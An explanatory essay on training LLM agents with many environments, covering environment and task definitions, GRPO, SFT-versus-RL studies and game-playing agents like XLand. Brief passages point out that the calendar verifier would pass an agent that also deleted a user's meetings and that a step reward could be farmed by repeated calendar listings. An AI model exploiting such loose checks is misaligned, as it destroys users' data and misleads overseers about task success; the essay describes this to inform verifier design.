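# Training general-purpose LLM agents by scaling environments

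## What an environment is, and what can be scaled

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues. An LLM agent uses such a model to do a task in steps. At each step, the model calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next call. An agent might book a meeting, fix a bug in a code repository, or fill in a spreadsheet this way.

Developers can improve an LLM agent by enlarging the model, by adding to a static dataset (a training set fixed before training starts), or by letting the model practise in environments. An environment is a runnable set of rules that determines what the agent can do, what its actions change, and what it sees afterwards. Building environments is now a business. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed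 spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

The hope behind much of this work is that an agent trained under many sets of rules will cope with rules it has never seen. Testing this requires clear definitions, because people often mean quite different things by "adding environments."

### A calendar as an environment

The Calendar Gym is a simulated office calendar service. Turing, a company that supplies training data and environments to AI developers, built it and describes it in *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026). The service stores users, calendars, events and permissions in a database. The agent cannot access this database directly and instead uses about 25 tools. For example, `calendars_list` returns a user's calendars, `events_insert` creates an event, and `acl_insert` gives someone a permission on a calendar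 (ACL stands for access control list).

A task specifies a goal within the environment, starting conditions, and a test of success. In one of Turing's examples, the goal is to let Alice edit Bob's project calendar. A sensible approach is to list the calendars, check who has access to Bob's, add Alice as a writer, and check again to confirm the change. A trajectory is the ordered record of every observation, action, and piece of feedback in such an attempt.

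When the agent stops, a verifier checks whether the attempt succeeded. Here the verifier is a database query that counts the entries giving Alice the role of writer or owner on that calendar, and the attempt succeeds if the count is 1. The query doesn't check how the agent got there or what else it changed, so an agent that also deleted some of Bob's meetings would pass. The program resets the database before the next attempt, so every attempt starts from the same state.

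### How a model learns from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples. For the calendar, a developer would collect trajectories in which a person or a stronger model granted the permission correctly, then train the model until it tends to make the same calls in the same situations. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes imitating a teacher model as the traditional approach. A single good trajectory per task can be enough. The environment only has to run while the trajectories are being recorded, but the recordings don't show how it would respond to actions the teacher never took.

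Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts by making rewarded behaviour more likely. It needs a working environment and a verifier throughout training, and attempts with different outcomes. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL in turn. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, started with SFT on 40,000 trajectories generated by a ByteDance model, then used RL with 5,000 samples.

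The RL method in that project, and in many others in this field, is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries the permission task eight times, which is the group size in *Agent-World*. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Say two of them give Alice her access and six do not. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The mean reward μ is then 0.25, and the standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

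Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six failures about −0.58 each. Training then makes the tokens (word fragments) of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. In the usual form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An unnecessary call in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the call that completed the task.

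Two mechanisms keep each update small. In *Agent-World*'s settings, making a token from a successful attempt more likely stops improving the training objective once its probability reaches 1.28 times the old value, and making a token from a failed attempt less likely stops improving it once the probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

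Because the group supplies its own baseline, GRPO doesn't need a critic, the second model that the older method PPO trains to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the group baseline is less informative when the group is small or its rewards vary little. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. *MintAct* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer desktop, filters out such tasks. It samples eight trajectories per task, keeps the tasks with mixed results, and favours those that the model solves about half the time.

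### The parts of an environment and of a task

The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) formally defines an environment as E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y) and a task as x = (g, c, ρ₀, v). The calendar contains an example of each part.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| S | State space: every condition the environment can be in | Every possible content of the database, including events the agent never sees |
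| A | Action interface | The tools, and the arguments each one accepts |
| T | Transition dynamics: what an action changes | `acl_insert` adds a permission, if the caller has the right to grant it |
| O | Observation space | Everything a tool can return: lists, confirmations, error messages |
| Ω | Observation interface: how the state appears to the agent | A colleague's event shows up as "busy", without details |
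| Y | Environment signals | The success flag and reward after each call, and the notice that the attempt is over |
| g | Goal | Alice can edit Bob's project calendar |
| c | Constraints | For instance, nobody else's access may change |
| ρ₀ | Initial conditions | The users, events and permissions in the database at the start |
| v | Success verifier | The query that must return 1 |

The software is split the same way. According to *Calendar Environment*, Hugging Face's documentation for the version anyone can download, a developer sets up a new scenario by editing a configuration file. The file has separate fields for the user's request (g), general instructions to the agent (a natural place for c), the starting database (ρ₀) and the verifying queries (v). The tools and permission rules are in the server's code.

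Y and v are easy to confuse. Turing's built-in reward function gives 1 point for each call that works and deducts half a point for each one that fails, with a small bonus for finishing in under five steps. These rewards are signals in Y. Only v measures whether Alice got her access, and an agent could earn points by listing calendars over and over. The function also deducts 0.1 for using `acl_insert`, the call that adds Alice. The distinction is not entirely strict, because Zhang and colleagues also list verifier outputs among the signals in Y. A developer who changes only the test of success could therefore describe this as a change to Y or to v.

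Other papers draw the line between environment and task differently. Li and colleagues make the reward function part of the environment, as older RL theory does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) makes the environment part of the task, along with a problem and a verification system. All of these definitions are valid, but that of Zhang and colleagues has one advantage for judging claims about general agents, because it separates what the agent has to achieve from the rules under which it acts.

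### Trajectories, tasks and rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can scale. Trajectory scaling adds more or better attempts at largely the same tasks under the same rules, such as a thousand more recordings of agents granting calendar permissions. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions but keeps the same rules. For example, a request to move Thursday's review to an hour when all four attendees are free is a new task. An existing request also becomes a new task when it starts from a different database.

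Environment scaling changes the rules of the environment. For example, a calendar might apply a new permission only after the owner approves it, or replace `events_insert` with two tools, one to propose an event and one to confirm it. In the first case, an agent that has learned to call `acl_insert` and stop will fail on a request it used to handle. It has to discover the new rule from what the tools return and change its plan.

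A change of code is not always a change of rules in this sense, and Zhang and colleagues propose a test for telling the two apart, which they call behavioural distance. Let z be the record of one step, made up of an observation, an action and a signal. Then, for two environments E and E′,

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′) )

The distance is the largest difference between the records that any way of acting in the set Π produces when tried for H steps in each of the two environments. D can be any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the distance is zero, no way of acting in Π would reveal which environment the agent is in, and the two are the same for training purposes. Moving the Calendar Gym to another database engine might mean rewriting a lot of code and still leave the distance at zero. The approval rule produces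 a positive distance provided that Π includes some way of acting that tries to grant a permission, since ways of acting that only read events would not detect the rule.

Zhang and colleagues define this distance but do not measure it for any pair of environments. Rewording an error message is enough to make the distance positive, so a positive distance does not show that a change matters. The comparison also has to hold the starting data fixed. Two copies of the same calendar with different events return different lists, but by the paper's own definitions the starting data belong to the task, not the environment. The distance is perhaps most useful as a prompt to ask whether anything the agent could do in a new environment would turn out differently than in existing ones, given the same starting point.

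Many systems produce environments, tasks and trajectories together. Zhang and colleagues classify these systems first by their main product and use whether the rules changed as secondary evidence. A method counts as environment scaling only if it produces an environment that an agent can enter repeatedly under new rules. InfiniteWeb, which generates websites for training, counts as task scaling under this standard because its checks cover only the page elements and paths that particular tasks need. The standard does not settle every case. RandomWorld, a 2025 system, generates new tools programmatically, which looks like a change to the action interface A, but Zhang and colleagues list it under task scaling.

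### Harder, more varied, or adjusted to the agent

A second way to divide the field is by stage of the training process. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) describes a loop of generation, execution and feedback. The environment generates tasks, the agent attempts them, and the environment evaluates the resulting trajectories and keeps the useful ones for training. The improved agent then repeats the loop. Developers can extend each stage, for example by making tool outputs more realistic during execution or by scoring more often during feedback.

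At the generation stage, Huang and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often lump together when they call tasks "harder". Two of them are complexity and diversity. Complexity is the difficulty built into a task. Granting one permission takes a few calls, while rearranging a week of meetings across four calendars, with a different plan if one attendee declines, takes many calls and some branching. Diversity is the variety of tasks and environments, regardless of difficulty. A hundred requests to grant a permission, each with a longer chain of approvals, are high in complexity but low in diversity.

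Adaptive difficulty, which Huang and colleagues call dynamic scaling, means adjusting the difficulty of tasks to the agent's results. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a model practises sorting lists of numbers. Once the model gets 90% of the problems at the current top level right, the program adds a harder level with longer lists. This is useful with GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all succeed. With a fixed set of problems, such groups become more common as the model improves.

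These properties cut across the division into trajectories, tasks and rules. Longer approval chains or longer lists can raise the difficulty indefinitely without giving the agent new kinds of action or response. Huang and colleagues would still call this environment scaling, because they count everything outside the agent as environment, including users and other agents. Their definition is too wide for studying whether an agent can handle unfamiliar rules, because evidence that harder tasks help does not by itself show that more rule sets help.

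### Why the totals do not compare

Papers in this field often report how many environments they contain, but these counts are not directly comparable. Zeng and colleagues have 400 environments, each consisting of an input template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. The model sorts lists in one environment and solves Sudoku puzzles in another. It replies with an answer and has no tools to call. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the template, generator and checker all describe tasks, so the 400 environments are closer to 400 families of tasks under one very simple set of rules.

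*Agent-World* calls a database together with the tools that act on it an environment, and reports 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, or about ten tools each. The Calendar Gym is one environment in roughly this sense. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar total, 1,827, but calls its environments "task-oriented". The program that builds them makes tools for specific tasks, and adds more if the existing ones are not enough to solve the task.

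Barber and Denain found that coding environments commonly hold just one task, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds. The number of environments also depends on how tasks are stored. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), each of the roughly 2,400 tasks in the SWE-Gym collection has its own container image (a packaged copy of the files and software that the task needs), while the 60,000 tasks in SWE-Mirror share images. In *MintAct*, "environment instances" are copies of a desktop that run at the same time, and training used more than 200 of them.

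*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) collects 146 software libraries, which it counts as approximately 15,000 environments. It cautions that the number alone does not necessarily indicate diverse behaviour, since some libraries contain many closely related tasks.

The Calendar Gym could be counted as one environment, as several hundred if someone wrote that many scenarios for it, or as a hundred if a hundred agents were using separate copies. An agent could learn the same things from its rules in all three cases. To interpret a large total, a reader needs to know how many distinct sets of tools and rules it includes, which is hard to find out from many papers.

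### Does a stable deployment need more than new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues state the aim of environment scaling as an objective:

maximise over π and L: the average, over environments E drawn from p(E), of the expected signal Y(τ; E)

The policy π is how the agent chooses actions, the update rule L is how it revises its memory or other internal state with experience, and τ is the resulting trajectory. Task scaling inside one calendar E₀ maximises only V(E₀), the agent's average result on tasks in that calendar. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch by the average absolute difference between V(E) and V(E₀). An agent that solves 90% of tasks in the familiar calendar and 60% in each variant has a mismatch of 30 points. The algebra shows that the two aims can diverge, but whether training on many environments closes the gap has to be tested by experiment.

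The gap may not matter to a developer whose agent will work in one calendar service with tools and rules that hardly change. That developer may do better to generate more requests for that service than to invent other calendars. Specialising also makes evaluation simpler. Zhang and colleagues largely accept this for fixed domains. They claim that environment scaling becomes necessary when the agent must adapt to changed rules, or when researchers want to study learning that carries over from one environment to another.

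The paper also suggests that even a developer with a single target could train on close variants of it, so that small changes after deployment are less likely to break the agent. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and some of the variations it proposes, such as different entities in the same system, look more like new tasks than new rules. Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how stable the deployment is. A company with one calendar and a settled permission policy can probably get most of what it needs by training on a thousand more requests. A firm that sells a scheduling agent to other companies may face a new set of rules with every customer.

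## Deciding between a fixed dataset and an environment

A developer with one calendar service and a settled permission policy can either record a few thousand good trajectories for the model to imitate, or keep a live calendar and a verifier running while the model practises. Recordings are simpler, but many researchers think they fall short. Huang and colleagues argue that static datasets built from human knowledge are not enough to teach adaptive behaviour and long-term decision-making, because they are expensive, limited to what people already know, and do not react to the agent. The abstract of the NeurIPS *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents* calls environments the essential "data" for learning these skills.

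### Three properties of a static dataset

A "static, human-built dataset" is fixed once training starts, produced by people, and off-policy, meaning that it records someone else's behaviour rather than the model's own attempts. Many kinds of training data have only some of these three properties.

| Training method | Fixed before training? | Someone else's behaviour? | Made by people? |
|---|---|---|---|
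| SFT on a person's recorded calendar sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SFT on a stronger model's trajectories | Yes | Yes | No |
| SFT on the model's own earlier successes | Yes | Not at first, but increasingly as the model changes | No |
| RL on a fixed list of requests | The requests are, the attempts are not | No | Usually the requests |
| RL on requests that a program keeps generating | No | No | Only the program |

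The usual arguments against static datasets concern different properties. One is that human annotators are expensive, but a developer can record a stronger model instead and needs no environment during training. Another is that recordings cover only the situations an expert gets into, and recordings of a model have the same gap.

### How an imitator's errors add up

After one wrong call, an imitator may be in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

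Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the expert's situations. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the task lasts T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. With an average error rate of ε = 0.01 over T = 50 steps, the imitator's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as 25, half of the maximum cost of 50. This error rate adds up to 0.5 expected errors per task. In the worst case, the errors are all concentrated on the first step, so the imitator goes wrong there half the time and then gets every later step wrong too, for an average cost of 25. Errors do less damage when they are spread evenly.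 An agent that has a 1% chance of error at each step and can't recover gets through the whole task about 60% of the time and averages about 11 bad steps.

A better bound applies if ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When a mistake wastes a single step, u is 1 and the excess is at most Tε, or 0.5. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε, or 25. Whether the bound is closer to Tε or T²ε therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from its errors. An agent that invites the wrong colleague to a meeting can withdraw the invitation, but one that deletes a year of meetings without a record of them may be unable to restore them.

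Ross and colleagues reach the better bound with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This is still imitation, so it needs no reward, but it does need a running environment and an expert available to label new situations during training.

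Quadratic growth in error can also be avoided in some cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT normally uses for language models. It proves that the gap between the expert's performance and that of a model trained only on recordings grows only linearly with task length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the same parameters are used at every step. Under these conditions, consulting the expert during training brings no improvement unless further assumptions are made. The conditions are doubtful for LLM agents. A small model may be unable to represent a much larger one, and LLM experts usually choose their words partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts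 randomly.

Coding agents drift away from their teachers in practice. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured this drift in two models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It turned each model's history at each turn into a vector and measured how far the students' vectors were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This doesn't show how many failures the drift causes, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own earlier mistakes. Making the model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering helped.

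Lauffer and colleagues tested a relative of DAgger as a remedy. The student starts fixing a bug, and the expert takes over at a random turn within the first 30. If the result passes the tests, the student trains on the expert's part of the attempt. Their 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Training on 3,000 ordinary expert trajectories brought it to 36.0%, and training on 961 corrections plus 2,000 ordinary trajectories brought it to 40.0%. Training on the student's own successful attempts severely lowered its score, even after the researchers removed attempts that looped. Evidently, data can be on-policy and still be bad to imitate. The student seems to have benefited from seeing how a better agent would get out of difficulties the student had created.

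### Other routes, human ceilings and cost

Imitation also treats the recorded route as the right answer. Suppose the expert lists Bob's calendars before giving Alice access, while the model already has the calendar's identifier and would grant access directly. SFT makes the shorter route less likely even though it works. Huang and colleagues point out more generally that a single reference path gives no credit to other correct ones. A verifier that checks the final database accepts both routes. But a dataset can also hold several routes for each task, so this objection applies mainly to datasets that record only one or a few.

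The most ambitious argument for environments, made most strongly by Silver and Sutton (2025) in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is that human data limit how good an agent can become. They argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, or soon will, and that these data don't contain theorems or technologies no one has discovered yet. They also argue that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will fall behind as the agent improves, whereas the data from its own interaction with an environment will improve with it. Human raters can also limit an agent if they reward actions that look good before anyone knows the results, because the agent then can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton would rather reward measured consequences, such as a student's exam results for an agent that teaches.

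Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go. Both programs had an exact check of success, which most office work lacks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents never progressed from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems, but they expect agents that use ordinary computer interfaces to do so. Because AlphaProof began with human proofs, it supports adding experience to human data more than replacing that data. The limit that human data puts on performance also matters only for tasks where an agent should do better than the people it learns from.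 For tasks such as managing calendar permissions, competent human performance is usually enough.

Cost favors environments over fixed datasets less than it first appears to. Recording skilled people is expensive, but machine-written trajectories avoid much of that expense. The billion-dollar budget that Barber and Denain mention suggests that environments are expensive too.

### What direct comparisons found

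The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued from the same point with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included these new values. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

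| Test (per cent correct) | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, other colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

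For the new direction words, the figures are shares of correct steps. RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one. Some of the gains are small, though, and part of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer within an attempt after reading the verifier's comments. RL improved the text card game with new values by only about half a point with one check per problem, compared with six points with ten checks.

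Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT and traced much of it to the prompts. For one task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, every training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right. When a test prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4, the SFT models scored zero. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still play the game, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they never changed during training.

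Randomising the action names during training raised the Qwen model's success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised it to at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for RL. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, this version of SFT solved 40% and RL solved 10%. Randomising the names resembles a very small case of environment scaling, because the names varied and the model had to read them.

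The comparison is not entirely fair to RL. The written reasoning came from a model trained with RL on the same puzzle, and the RL version of the Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles it had trained on, which suggests the RL run was weak. RL also kept a lead in one card test, where the Llama model had to use five cards instead of four.

The amount of data is another confound. In RL, a model often makes eight attempts at each problem, while in SFT it often trains on one correct solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this difference in models trained on mathematics and then tested on twelve tests of general reasoning. RL raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one solution per problem scored lower than RL. SFT on about 138,000 attempts, as many as were used in RL,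 did about as well as RL. About 98,000 of these attempts had wrong final answers, but they may still have contained useful steps.

Hou and colleagues found that SFT on solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model produced more general reasoning than SFT on solutions from a larger model. A mixture of 90% RL-trained model solutions and 10% larger-model solutions beat RL. Getting the best SFT data therefore requires running RL first. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, which is consistent with the objection to recording a single route. They did not test agents that use tools over many turns.

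The debate over whether RL generalizes better than SFT is hard to settle because the studies differ in design. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, that another well-known study trained only briefly, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that handle images and text, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

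It is clearer why RL preserves old abilities better than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when both methods reach similar performance on a new task, RL preserves much more of what the model could do before. Models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task moved from the original model's, and RL moved it less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this to on-policy data and not to other parts of the RL algorithm. SFT forgot substantially less when the researchers regenerated its examples from the current model at every pass through the data, but not when they generated the examples only once, from the starting model. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the training data come from the model itself and how recently they were generated.

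### Learning from consequences without a reward

Many environments can execute an agent's actions but have no dependable verifier. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was correct. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) proposes a method for such cases. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the model suggests a few actions of its own, the environment carries them out, and the developer records what happens. In the calendar, the model might try to add an event where it lacks permission and get an error message.

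The model can learn from these records in two ways, neither of which uses a reward. In implicit world modelling, it first learns to predict the result of each action, then imitates the expert as usual. In self-reflection, it writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better than an alternative, given the results of both, and learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

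Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with all three small models in the main comparison, though the gains varied a lot. Self-reflection raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success at planning trips from 17.2% to 32.2%, but its score for answering questions by search only from 41.0 to 41.8. On an online shopping benchmark, the methods needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat imitation of the full set. They also helped on altered versions of three benchmarks, although some scores stayed low. For instance, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 7.6% to 12.9% on a tool-use test with functions or arguments removed.

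The benefit appears to come from contact with the environment. In a control experiment, the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and its success at online shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it tried alternatives and based its explanations on the actual results, success rose from 47.3% to 58.2%. However, the developer has to be able to return the environment to each recorded situation.

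### When each choice is reasonable

Even a developer who prefers RL depends on static data. Pretraining on text supplies the knowledge of language, code and calendars that an agent needs to succeed occasionally, and GRPO gets no training signal from a request that the agent always fails. Every RL run that Chu and colleagues tried without SFT failed, because the model rambled and the verifier could not find an answer to reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise got their worst results from GRPO with no supervised stage, and their best from GRPO after early experience. SFT is not always necessary, since DeepSeek did without it on a different base model. Too much SFT can also do harm. After Chu and colleagues overtrained a model with SFT, RL could not restore its performance on new rules. Recent systems use both methods at scale. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes an agent for command-line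 work, reports SFT on more than 290 billion tokens before RL in environments.

A fixed dataset is a reasonable choice when tasks are short or mistakes are easy to undo, when good trajectories are easy to collect, and when the deployed service will look like the recorded one. The developer should still vary the wording and names in the prompts, include several routes to the same goal, and record the reasoning behind each action. If the model almost never succeeds, starting with SFT makes sense regardless of which training method follows.

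Running the environment is worthwhile when tasks take dozens of steps and the agent keeps reaching situations that the recordings don't cover. If a stronger model is available, it can take over partway through a task and show the agent how to recover. Without a trustworthy verifier, early experience is an option. RL is the better choice when the verifier is reliable and the agent already succeeds some of the time, particularly if the agent has to keep its other abilities or outperform anyone who could demonstrate the task.

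After choosing RL, a developer still has to decide how many environments to use. The comparisons above mostly compared training methods on the same tasks, and did not test whether adding environments with different rules helps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained with RL handled harder tasks well in a familiar environment but transferred less of what they had learned to unfamiliar ones.

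## What game-playing agents showed about training on many generated worlds

Before researchers trained LLMs in large numbers of environments, they trained game-playing agents this way. These agents were neural networks trained by RL from random weights, so they started with no general knowledge of the world. Games suited this approach because a program can generate millions of different worlds with little compute and score every attempt exactly, and researchers can set some worlds aside for testing.

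### Learning levels by heart

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random number. They trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested all of them on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable with 16,000 levels, and the agents with the unlimited supply did best.

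Every agent trained for 256 million steps. With 100 levels, that is about 2.6 million steps per level. A good run takes 50 to 500 steps, so the agent could replay each level thousands of times and learn the moves that worked there. An agent with the unlimited supply played about 2 million levels, averaging roughly 130 steps on each, and almost never saw one twice. It benefited only from learning things that applied across levels, such as jumping when an obstacle is near. The usual explanation of why variety helps is that an agent can earn the reward by memorising a small set of levels, but a general rule is easier to learn when there are many.

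Cobbe and colleagues also found that replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones during training on 500 levels raised its scores on new levels. This is probably because a memorised sequence of moves fails once something interrupts it. However, they cite earlier maze experiments in which similar techniques often failed to prevent memorising.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. In each game, a program varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. The researchers trained separate agents for each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on those levels than on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

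In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set grew past a certain size. Memorising alone doesn't easily explain this, because a larger set leaves less training time for each level. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of levels acts as a curriculum, so that skills learned on some levels help with others.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The Atari benchmark popular at the time worked in roughly the same way as the fixed sequence, so a high score on it could partly reflect a memorised route.

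Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on unseen levels, even though they have more room to memorise. They compared three versions of one network design, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, after training each on 500 levels per game. A smaller, older design barely learned at all. It therefore seems unlikely that agents learn general rules because they run out of room to memorise. A lack of repetition is a more plausible reason.

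These results concern new levels of familiar games. The goal and rules of each game stayed the same, so the results are evidence for what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling.

### New goals in XLand

XLand, a simulated 3D environment from the AI company DeepMind, varied the goals as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a game and a set of other players. A program makes each world by arranging floors and ramps on a grid and adding cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. Combining about 200 relations gives more than 10³⁷ different two-player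 games.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps. The program tested each candidate task and dropped those that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. In one comparison, removing this filter cut performance by about 65%. Earlier methods such as POET and PAIRED also fitted levels to the agent's ability.

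Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 11,746 generated tasks that it had not trained on. It earned some reward on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, since a player gets a reward for every step on which its goal is met and needs only one such step out of 900 to succeed. A better measure is the agent's performance on 42 hand-designed tasks, where it met its goal on an average of 585 of the 900 steps.

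The handmade tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which the agent had played in training. As the seeker, it stayed close to its opponent to keep it in sight. As the hider, it often went up a ramp and kept to the far side of a platform. In another task, it had to reach an object on a higher floor in a world with no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab, and walked up it. DeepMind says such behaviour often looked accidental, although it occurred consistently.

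Hide and seek was partly familiar to the agent, because it had trained on games in which its goal was to see the other player while that player had a different goal. Much of what Stooke and colleagues showed is skill with new combinations of familiar parts, which is still a good deal more than Procgen had tested.

Training in XLand also made later learning faster. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 30 minutes on each of a selection of the handmade tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while new agents trained for 30 minutes reached 9% and usually earned nothing.

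### AdA and the discovery of rules

In the first version of XLand, objects behaved the same way in every task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added production rules, each with a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear in their place. Because the rules differ between tasks, adding them is environment scaling in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. The program can also hide rules from the agent, which then has to find them by experiment.

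The agent, called AdA, trained on each task for one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory of earlier trials, so it could earn more reward by exploring early and using what it found later. In testing, the network's weights were fixed, so any improvement between trials had to come from memory. In one handmade task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together makes them disappear. AdA was still trying out combinations when it had only one or two trials, but with eight it did nearly as well as a version that had trained on the test tasks.

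Extra trials improved AdA's performance on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 handmade tasks, its median score rose with practice about as steeply as that of human players. The human players reported lag, which makes the scores themselves harder to compare than the rates of improvement.

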